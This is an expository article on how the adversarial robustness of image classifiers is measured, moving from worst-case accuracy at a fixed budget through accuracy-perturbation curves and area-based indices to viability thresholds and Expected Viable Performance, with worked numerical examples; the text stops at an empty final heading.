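# Measuring adversarial robustness beyond worst-case accuracy: viability thresholds and expected performance under perturbation

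## Worst-case accuracy and why it is the usual measure

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter. Most research on it concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several fixed classes. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, the field's standard benchmark, takes a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and returns one of ten labels, such as airplane, cat or truck. The best classifiers label nearly all of the test pictures correctly. But in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that an attacker can make a neural network mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to see.

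Researchers usually report robustness as the percentage of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under the worst alteration of a fixed size. Other measures are meant to keep information that this percentage discards. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) proposed one that counts a classifier's performance only over the range of alterations where it stays good enough to use. All of these measures share a few basic ideas about what an alteration is and how large it may be.

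### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A perturbation is a change to an input, made by an attacker or occurring naturally, that should not change the correct answer. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. A CIFAR-10 picture x is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and the classifier receives the sum x + δ.

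The size of δ depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. In an image of four grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) changes every pixel a little. Its L∞ norm is 0.03 and its L2 norm is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. The perturbation (0.06, 0, 0, 0) changes only one pixel. Its L2 norm is also 0.06, but its L∞ norm is 0.06 instead of 0.03.

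The two norms differ much more when an image has 3,072 values. The largest perturbation that an evaluation allows is its budget, ε. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the customary budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps up or down. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A perturbation that uses the whole L2 budget of 0.5 on one value changes it by about sixteen times the L∞ budget. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means very little unless its norm is stated.

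### Definition and estimation

Let f be the classifier and let x₁, …, xₙ be the test inputs, with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Worst-case accuracy at budget ε is

a(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min{ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an input counts as correct only if the classifier is right under every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation at all. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, also called clean accuracy. A larger budget only adds perturbations to the set, so a(ε) never rises as ε grows. Many papers call a(ε) robust accuracy or adversarial accuracy.

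Nobody can compute the minimum by trying every perturbation. Even if each value moves only in steps of 1/255, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, and the number of possible images has more than 3,700 digits. Evaluators therefore run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier err.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack on which many others build. It starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. For each value in the picture, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by a small step α in the harmful direction and pulls back any value that has gone more than ε from the original. In symbols, each round replaces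 δ with

proj( δ + α · sign ∇L(f(x + δ), y) )

where proj does the pulling back. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten rounds with steps of 2/255 during training and forty rounds for their cheaper tests.

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, runs an attack like this on the training pictures and adjusts the classifier to lower its loss on the perturbed versions. Formally, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the highest loss within the budget ε, averaged over the training data: min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ), y) ].

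A successful attack proves that the classifier errs on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no error exists, because a stronger, undiscovered attack might succeed. The share of inputs on which the attack fails is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

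The overestimate can be large. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scores 51.31% at 8/255 under fifty rounds of PGD and 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close each came to the best combined result of all the tested attacks. The software also affected the results, as one improved version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. An evaluator who used the second library would have overestimated the classifiers' robustness.

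Some defences also disrupt the search through gradient masking. They distort the gradient so that following it doesn't lead to the perturbations that cause errors, even though those perturbations still exist. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. They recommended adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against the specific defence with full knowledge of how it works.

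For a few classifiers, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, so the true figure lies between the proven and measured accuracies. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64%, so its worst-case accuracy at 8/255 is known to within half a percentage point. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Carlini and colleagues noted that such proofs generally work only for networks designed with provability in mind, and that the best unproven defences had far higher estimated robustness.

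### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most evaluators now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists the four as APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB and Square. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, and APGD-T pushes the picture towards particular wrong labels. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Square makes random changes to square patches of the picture and uses no gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking.

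AutoAttack combines the results of several attacks by counting a picture as misclassified if any of them fools the classifier. Suppose that one attack fools a classifier on pictures 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and another on pictures 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 70%, but together they fool the classifier on five pictures, so 50% is a better estimate of worst-case accuracy. Running several attacks takes a lot of computing time. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one H100 graphics processor to test a single large classifier on 1,000 inputs.

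RobustBench collects AutoAttack results at fixed budgets. If a stronger attack has since lowered a score, it also lists the lower figure as the best-known robust accuracy. As of late 2026, the best result for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 is 73.71%, from a classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists that classifier first. A classifier called MeanSparse is second at 73.10%, though Bunzel names it the most robust, using its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. The attack that lowered this score replaces the part of the network that makes the gradient misleading with a smoother substitute. Other entries' scores have fallen much further, one from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%.

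Ordinary training gives no protection at this budget. The leaderboard's standard classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a worst-case accuracy of 0%. The adversarially trained classifier that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a worst-case accuracy of 44.04%, and the 98 robust classifiers in Bunzel's survey average 53.44%. Those 98 classifiers are less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones. They average 87.49% clean accuracy, and Bunzel reports an average loss of 7.59 percentage points compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

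A perfect score is probably out of reach, partly because of the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the perturbed pictures that had fooled their best classifier. They estimated that about 10% of the pictures AutoAttack produces no longer fit their original labels; a horse, for example, had stopped looking like a horse. Those changes are within the budget, but they alter the correct answer, which a perturbation is not supposed to do. The group's forecasts for larger classifiers and more data also level off near 90%. On this evidence, 73.71% is some 16 points below human performance, which is around 90% rather than 100%.

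### Why researchers report the worst case

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini and colleagues wrote as advice for people who test defences, is the usual reference for the reasoning behind worst-case accuracy. The simplest argument is that the attacker chooses the perturbation. If a spammer can word a message in a thousand ways and one of them passes the filter, the spammer will send that one, and the filter's success against the other 999 doesn't help. How far this makes an average meaningless depends on the attacker's knowledge and resources. Carlini and colleagues also advised evaluators to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone works out the secret.

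Their argument for measuring worst-case accuracy also applies to systems that nobody attacks. Suppose a system fails on one in a billion of the random conditions it may meet. A tester who tries a million of these conditions has just under a 0.1% chance (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000) of seeing a failure, and so almost certainly cannot tell this system from one that never fails. A search that actively looks for failures might find the difference. If a powerful attacker cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that random conditions will not either.

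Worst-case accuracy also doesn't require the evaluator to specify how likely each perturbation is. Let P be any probability distribution over perturbations within the budget. The classifier is right with probability 1 under P on every input that counts towards a(ε), and the remaining inputs contribute zero or more, so average accuracy under P is at least a(ε). This guarantee holds for fog, sensor noise or a clumsy attacker, provided that the perturbations stay within the budget. However, it applies to the true a(ε). The figure in a paper is an upper bound on a(ε), so average accuracy can in principle be lower than that figure. Worst-case accuracy also still relies on an assumption about probability, which is that the test inputs are a fair sample of those the classifier will receive.

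The third argument is practical, because readers can compare results if every paper uses the same norm and budget. Cinà and colleagues complain that tests of attacks often lack such a standard. Some papers report success rates at a fixed budget and others report the median size of the perturbation needed, which makes comparison across papers unreliable. Wang and colleagues compare classifiers only where the task, norm, budget, attack settings and test inputs are the same. RobustBench marks the entries that used a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. A stated budget also makes a claim of robustness testable, since finding an error within that budget refutes the claim for that input.

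The attacker and the one-in-a-billion failure are reasons to take the worst perturbation in the set. Comparability is a reason to agree on a budget, but it doesn't have to be 8/255. An attacker who can shift pixel values by eight steps can usually shift them by nine. Carlini and colleagues called the norm-based setting highly limited as a description of real threats, and observed that someone who disguises malware need not keep the change small, so long as the program still does its harm. They defended the setting as a minimum, because a classifier that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Their checklist also includes clean accuracy and the attack's success rate over a range of budgets. According to Bunzel, however, the standard report of a new robust classifier gives only clean accuracy and accuracy at one budget.

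### Three choices in every robustness number

A classifier's behaviour under perturbation can be recorded as a table showing whether it is right or wrong for each input under each perturbation. To reduce this table to one number, an evaluator has to decide how to combine results across inputs, across perturbations of the same size, and across different sizes. Worst-case accuracy uses a single fixed size and is the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation allowed at that size.

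An invented example shows how much each decision matters. It has three pictures, each with ten possible perturbations of size 0.1 and ten more of size 0.2. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Picture | Correct out of ten, size 0.1 | Correct out of ten, size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

At a budget of 0.1, the classifier is always right on A and C, so its worst-case accuracy is 67%. Averaging over the ten perturbations instead of taking the worst gives 29 correct answers out of 30, or 97%. Keeping the worst perturbation but raising the budget to 0.2 lowers accuracy to 33%, because the classifier is then always right only on A. At 0.1, taking both the worst perturbation and the worst picture, instead of the mean over pictures, gives zero because of one wrong answer on B. Worst-case accuracy scores B, with one failure in ten perturbations, the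 same as a picture the classifier gets wrong under all ten. Measures based on random perturbations are meant to distinguish these cases.

The other common definition of robustness in Carlini and colleagues' paper, the minimum adversarial distance r(x), does not fix the perturbation size. It is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err on input x, or zero if the classifier already errs. This is also a worst-case measure, because it covers perturbations in every direction. Researchers use both the mean and the median to combine these distances across inputs. If five pictures have distances of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.1, the median is 0.1, but the mean is 0.5, mostly because of the one unusually stable picture.

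The choice of a single perturbation budget ε matters most when two classifiers lose accuracy at different rates. Suppose classifier S, with standard training, has a worst-case accuracy of a(ε) = 0.95 − 1.9ε, and classifier R, with adversarial training, has a(ε) = 0.80 − 0.4ε. Both formulas hold until accuracy reaches zero. At a budget of 0.25, S scores 47.5% and R scores 70%, so a paper that used this budget would report R as much more robust. At a budget of 0.05, the ranking reverses, with S at 85.5% and R at 78%.

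## Accuracy as a curve over perturbation sizes

The ranking of S and R depends on the budget, so a fair comparison has to cover more than one budget. Measuring worst-case accuracy at every budget gives the accuracy-perturbation curve, the graph of a(ε) against ε. For S, the curve is a straight line from 95% down to zero at ε = 0.5. The line for R starts lower, at 80%, but doesn't reach zero until ε = 2. The two lines cross at ε = 0.1, where both classifiers are 76% accurate. S is more accurate at smaller budgets and R at larger ones. At ε = 0.5, R is still 60% accurate, while S's accuracy is zero.

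In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed using the whole curve instead of single numbers. They plotted the share of inputs a classifier gets wrong, so their curves rise where a(ε) falls. Other papers call the same graph a robustness-perturbation curve or a security evaluation curve.

The curve carries the same information as the minimum adversarial distances of the test inputs, because a(ε) is the share of inputs whose distance r(x) is greater than ε. For the five earlier pictures, with distances of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.1, accuracy is 80% for budgets below 0.1, then 40% until 0.2, 20% until 2.1, and zero after that. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to test each budget separately. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each picture, and sorting the sizes of these perturbations gives the whole curve.

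Each norm gives its own accuracy curve. A linear classifier multiplies the input values by weights w, adds a constant b and decides by the sign of the total. For such classifiers, Göpfert and colleagues showed that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ under L2 and |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ under L∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the ratio between the two distances is the same for every input. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the accuracy curve. In one of their examples, every data point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic decision boundary, so the L2 curve drops to zero in a single step, while the L∞ curve drops in several.

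### How often the ranking changes

Few researchers published such curves at first. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful of budgets and five for a full range. Three of the full-range papers studied randomised smoothing, a defence whose proofs produce a distance for each input anyway.

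They then compared five small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One had standard training and four had some form of robust training. The table shows their L∞ error rates converted to accuracies.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
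| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. It is last by only one point, but it goes from 5 points ahead of the robust-loss network to 19 points behind it. All three budgets were in common use at the time, so a paper could have supported either ranking with an ordinary choice of budget.

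A curve can also show that training has fit one budget too closely. If training moves the decision boundary just beyond a distance of ε from most inputs, accuracy is high at ε but drops quickly for larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues saw the slope change near the training budget of 0.1 in two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothing. They treated this as a possible sign of such overfitting.

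They also proved that crossings can be arbitrarily frequent. For any two disjoint finite sets of positive budgets, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second. In a small example built the same way, inputs are single numbers, and the correct label is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. Classifier C answers 1 for inputs of −4 or more, and classifier D answers 1 for inputs of 4 or more. The seven test inputs are one at −4.5, two at −6.5, two at 5.5 and two at 7.5, so both classifiers are right on all of them.

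Each negative input lies 0.5 or 2.5 from C's boundary, and each positive input lies 1.5 or 3.5 from D's. All other distances exceed 8. At a budget of 1, C gets six of the seven inputs right and D gets all seven. At 2, C gets six and D gets five; at 3, C gets four and D gets five; and at 4, C gets four and D gets three. Adding inputs at suitable distances would produce more crossings. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, since its proof constructs both the data and the classifiers. Experiments are needed to find out how common crossings are.

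The norm matters here too, even for linear classifiers, because changing it stretches each curve horizontally by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. The L2 and L∞ distances to the decision boundary are equal for weights (1, 0), but for weights (1, 1) the L2 distance is √2 times the L∞ distance. Switching from L∞ to L2 therefore leaves the first classifier's curve unchanged and stretches the second's by 41%, which can make the curves cross. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under L2 but not under L∞.

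For larger and more recent classifiers, the best evidence comes from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 robust classifiers on 1,000 pictures each. Twenty were for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper ranked the classifiers with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Across those sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers changed rank by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet classifiers changed by at least two under L∞.

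Changes in rank can exaggerate differences in accuracy. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 classifiers score between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of two points can move one of them past the other four. Some larger gaps also reverse: a classifier trained against three norms at once scores 58.9% at that budget, compared with 71.1% for one trained only against L∞, but it overtakes the other at larger L2 budgets.

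Under L∞, the norm that most papers use, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose curves cross beyond the customary budget. One of the two, both ImageNet classifiers, leads by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger sizes. If that count is right, most of the reordering under L∞ happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more, as it does for S and R. The usual ranking is then mostly reliable for someone who expects attacks at the customary L∞ budget or a little above it, but not for someone who expects smaller perturbations.

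### The distances behind the curve

Attacks give only upper bounds on r(x). In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues found lower bounds using a verifier, a program that, given enough time, either proves that no perturbation of size ε causes an error or finds one that does. The critical ε of an input is the largest size for which the verifier can prove that no perturbation causes an error. In theory, it differs from r(x) by a negligible amount.

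They examined 12 conventionally trained networks for MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. For up to 100 training and 100 test images per network, they searched 200 L∞ perturbation sizes between 0.001 and 0.399, with a one-hour limit on each verifier query. The curves for two of the networks, net and relu_4_1024, cross, and the evidence for this is proofs rather than attacks, except for a few queries that the verifier failed to settle. At a perturbation size of 0.012, net is safe on 100% of its training images and relu_4_1024 on 93%, but at 0.04 the figures are 49% and 66%.

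Bosman and colleagues left out the images that a network misclassified before any perturbation, so all their curves start at 100%. If S and R are treated this way, their formulas become 1 − 2ε and 1 − 0.5ε, and R is ahead at every budget above zero. The crossing between S and R therefore comes entirely from their difference in clean accuracy. Since the curves for the two MNIST networks both start at 100%, their crossing must come from how the networks' distances are spread.

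For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. If that held generally, three numbers would describe a whole accuracy-perturbation curve: clean accuracy A, and the mean μ and standard deviation s of ln r(x) over the inputs that the classifier gets right. The formula would be

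a(ε) = A · [1 − Φ((ln ε − μ) / s)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An evaluator could then estimate the curve from a small sample. The evidence for this is thin, though. With at most 100 pictures, the test could easily miss a moderate departure, and most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not fit the log-normal shape.

The distances also differ from network to network. The average rank correlation between two networks' critical ε values was 0.55 on training pictures and 0.39 on test pictures, so a digit that is fragile for one network is often, but far from always, fragile for another. Adversarial training generally raised the whole distribution of critical ε values, for sturdy pictures as well as the most fragile ones.

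On harder datasets, verification is too slow to replace attacks. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the verifier resolved none of the queries for 62% of the test images. Curves for large image classifiers are therefore estimated using attacks.

### The area under the curve

A whole curve is awkward to put in a table or to rank by, so several researchers have summarised it by the area beneath it. This area has a simple meaning. For a single input, the curve has height 1 until ε reaches r(x) and height 0 afterwards. It is a rectangle of width r(x), and its area is r(x). The curve for the test set is the average of these rectangles, so its area is the average of their areas:

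∫₀^∞ a(ε) dε = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∫₀^∞ 1[r(xᵢ) > ε] dε = (1/n) · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The full area under the accuracy-perturbation curve is thus the mean minimum adversarial distance. For the five pictures it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.5, which equals the mean of their distances. For S it is ½ × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.2375, and for R it is ½ × 0.80 × 2 = 0.80. By this measure R is more than three times as robust as S, although S is more accurate at every budget below 0.1.

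The full area under the curve is a flawed measure of robustness. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of the test set, whatever the size of the perturbation, so the area under its curve is infinite.

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, avoided this by counting only the area above the accuracy of a naive classifier. If N is the naive accuracy, their Accuracy-Robustness Area is

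ARA = ∫₀^∞ max(a(ε) − N, 0) dε

The program that always answers "cat" now scores zero. With N = 0.1, S scores 0.190 and R scores 0.613. When the curve is nearly straight, the area is about ½ · E · (A − N), where A is clean accuracy and E is the perturbation size at which the curve meets the naive level.

Woods and colleagues measured perturbation size as the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, so a change from all black to all white has size 1. On CIFAR-10, the Accuracy-Robustness Area was 0.0013 for a standard network, 0.0124 for an adversarially trained network from Madry's group, and 0.0197 for Woods and colleagues' own network. Their network had much lower clean accuracy than the one from Madry's group (68.4% against 90.9%) and was more accurate only at sizes above 0.013. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is an L2 norm of 0.013 × √3,072, or about 0.72, so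 a test at the customary L2 budget of 0.5 would have ranked the network from Madry's group higher.

On ImageNet their network reached 0.0053, which they reported as 2.4 times the previous best of 0.0022. The older figure comes from randomised smoothing, which gives provable lower bounds on the distances, whereas an attack gives upper bounds. Some of the gap may be due to this difference.

Even after a baseline is subtracted, a few very stable inputs can dominate the mean, as in the five-picture example, where one input supplies 84% of the area. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied what happens when a field adopts such a mean as its target. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the underlying network gives that answer with probability p, the smoothed classifier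 provably keeps it within an L2 distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average certified radius is the mean of these distances, counting wrong answers as zero.

This radius grows steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes. One classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, and the other always predicts the same class. With 100 noisy copies per input, the useful classifier has the higher average radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 or more, the constant classifier has the higher average (0.913 against 0.909 at 200).

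Real training methods showed the same bias. The methods that had raised the average radius on CIFAR-10 did worse on hard inputs than plain training on noisy images did. Sun and colleagues then deliberately dropped hard inputs during training, gave easy ones more weight, and obtained the highest average radius yet reported on that dataset. Part of this bias is specific to smoothing, because an ordinary minimum distance doesn't depend on a steep function like Φ⁻¹. But any mean distance rises by the same amount whether a developer moves a safe input from 2.0 to 2.1 or a fragile one from 0 to 0.1.

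### How a weak attack raises the curve

An attack returns a distance d(x) that is at least r(x). The measured curve therefore never lies below the true one, and a weak attack can raise it at every size except zero. Suppose an attack on S always finds perturbations 1.5 times as large as necessary. The measured curve then falls to zero at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the area under it grows by half, and accuracy at a budget of 0.25 appears to be 63% instead of 47.5%. If the evaluator has measured R correctly, the curves appear to cross at 0.17 instead of 0.1, and S wrongly looks better for budgets in between.

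Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used areas to measure how much an attack overestimates robustness. They ran many attacks on the same classifier and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each picture. These smallest distances give the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks can produce. Let ε₀ be the size at which this lowest curve reaches zero, let B be the area beneath it, and let M be the area up to ε₀ under the curve from the single attack being judged. The score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index, is

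AOI = (a(0) · ε₀ − M) / (a(0) · ε₀ − B)

The product a(0) · ε₀ is the area of a box whose height is the clean accuracy and whose width is ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has the whole box under its curve and scores 0, while one that matches the best result on every picture scores 1. In the example with S, the box has an area of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, B is 0.2375 and M is 0.317, so the attack scores two thirds. The score uses the box because raw areas depend on the clean accuracy of the classifier under attack, which would make scores from different classifiers hard to compare.

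Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and very few outperformed the rest. The scores of 90.9% and 26% for one attack in two software libraries are values of this index. AutoAttack scores higher, from 93.6% to almost 100% across the 30 classifiers and three norms in *Adversarial Frontiers*, and at least 98% under L∞. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to estimate its curves by running it at ten perturbation sizes and joining the points.

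An attack that scores above 90% can still overestimate robust accuracy by several points. On one ImageNet classifier, AutoAttack scores 93.7% under L2 and gives an accuracy of 20.3% at the usual budget of 3.0, but a combination of minimum-norm attacks lowers that accuracy to 15.5%. The index also can't detect an error that all the attacks in the pool share, because a score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better.

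Further attacks can only lower a classifier's accuracy curve, so a short test is sometimes enough to reject a new classifier. Scionis and colleagues measured attack length in queries, the forward and backward passes that an attack makes through the network. One CIFAR-10 classifier's L∞ curve after 4,000 queries per image was entirely below another's after 12,000. Running the remaining 8,000 queries on the weaker classifier could not have closed the gap. This argument assumes that more queries would barely lower the stronger classifier's curve.

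### Ranking classifiers by area

The same method can compare classifiers instead of attacks. For each picture, Scionis and colleagues took the largest minimum distance that any classifier in their pool achieved. These distances describe an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each picture as the best real classifier for that picture. The researchers call its curve the defence frontier. A classifier's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

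For example, one classifier might have distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 on three pictures, and another 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The frontier is the larger distance for each picture, so it is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The distances add up to 0.6 and 0.9 for the classifiers and 1.0 for the frontier, so the indices are 60% and 90%. Every classifier's total is divided by the same frontier total, so the index ranks the classifiers exactly as their mean distances do. The index also puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, but that scale depends on the pool. Adding a classifier that exceeds the frontier on some pictures raises the frontier and lowers every other classifier's index.

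The highest indices on CIFAR-10 are 87.7% under L∞ and 82.0% under L2. Scionis and colleagues also tested L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and L0, the number of places in the picture that change. The highest indices are 81.9% under L1 and 72.2% under L0. A different classifier ranks first under each of the four measures. The top classifier under L∞, from Gowal's group, ranks 16th of 20 under L2. A classifier trained against L1 perturbations ranks in the top three under L0, L1 and L2 but 16th under L∞.

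The index can also disagree with the usual ranking within a single norm. The classifier with the highest L∞ index has an accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, slightly behind two classifiers with 67.9% and 67.8%, whose indices are about four points lower. Its curve must be above theirs at other budgets, so either it leads at smaller ones or there are more crossings beyond the customary budget than the one Scionis and colleagues reported. Under L2, the classifier trained against three norms has an index of 60.4%, compared with 59.5% for its L∞-trained rival, although the rival is more than 11 points more accurate at the customary budget.

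Ranking by area avoids choosing a budget, but it weights every part of the curve equally. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a classifier is robust to small perturbations or large ones, and they advise users to consider which sizes matter for their purpose. More than half of R's area, 0.45 out of 0.80, comes from budgets above 0.5.

At large perturbation sizes, the correct answer becomes doubtful. Risse and colleagues found that the closest pictures from different classes are an L∞ distance of 0.27 apart in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 apart in a set of German traffic signs. The picture halfway between two of these is within half that distance of both, so no classifier can stay right on both under every perturbation once ε reaches about 0.135, or 34/255, for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs. Beyond these sizes, a classifier can gain area under the curve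 by keeping an answer that is no longer correct.

The area under the curve also counts accuracy too low to be useful. Between ε = 1.5 and ε = 2, R's accuracy is below 20%, but this range still adds 0.05 to R's area, which is about a fifth of S's total area.

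## A minimum level of performance that makes a classifier functional

Few people would use a classifier that is wrong more than four times out of five, as R is at the largest perturbation sizes. McCoppin and colleagues argue that below some level, differences in performance don't matter because nobody will use the system. Their example is a handwriting classifier for sorting mail. It saves working hours, but if more than 5% of its answers are wrong, the mistakes cost more than the saved hours are worth. The business is then better off sorting by hand, whether the classifier misreads 10% or 40% of the addresses.

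The idea builds on a definition of robustness from outside machine learning. *Robustness in a Variable Environment* (Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, 2012), a chapter on the evolution of decision-making, defines robustness as the extent to which a system maintains its function when some aspect of it is perturbed. One of its examples is a car engine, which performs worse at very low and very high temperatures. A graph of the engine's performance against temperature shows how robust it is to temperature, just as an accuracy-perturbation curve shows how robust a classifier is to changes in its inputs.

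Gluck and colleagues treat robustness as a matter of degree and give no general rule for turning such a graph into a score. They compare two strategies for an imaginary foraging animal. One works very well in some environments but fails completely in a slightly different one, while the other is steadier but does less well where the first does best. They call the question of which is better "formally unanswerable in any absolute sense", because a single collapse may be fatal in one problem, while only the average matters in another. McCoppin and colleagues narrow the definition by requiring the system to keep working at an acceptable level, so someone has to state what that level is.

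### The viable range

The viability threshold, τ, is the lowest performance at which a classifier is still worth using for a given purpose. The viable range, D_τ, is the perturbation size at which accuracy first falls below τ. In symbols,

D_τ = inf{ ε : a(ε) < τ }

where inf stands for the lower end of the set. With τ = 0.70, S's viable range is (0.95 − 0.70) / 1.9 = 0.13, and R's is (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.4 = 0.25. The table gives the ranges for other thresholds.

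| Threshold τ | Viable range of S | Viable range of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |

Worst-case accuracy is measured at a chosen perturbation size, whereas the viable range is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to a chosen minimum, τ. The ranking of S and R still depends on what we choose, and it reverses at τ = 0.76, where their accuracy curves cross. But a minimum accuracy may be easier to justify than a perturbation size. A mail-sorting business, for example, can work out how many errors it can tolerate even if it doesn't know how badly the addresses will be smudged.

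The viable range is also less sensitive to unusual inputs than the mean minimum adversarial distance. At τ = 0.5 it is the median distance, so making an already stable image more stable doesn't change it. But D_τ doesn't reflect how far accuracy exceeds τ within the range. At τ = 0.70, a classifier that is 71% accurate up to a perturbation size of 0.25 and then fails has the same viable range as one that is 99% accurate up to 0.25 and then fails. McCoppin and colleagues wanted to count both the accuracy and the width of the range, so they defined Expected Viable Performance as the area under the curve from zero to D_τ.

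A weak attack inflates the viable range as well as the area. An attack that finds perturbations 1.5 times as large as necessary would raise S's measured range at τ = 0.70 from 0.13 to 0.20.

### The same idea in engineering

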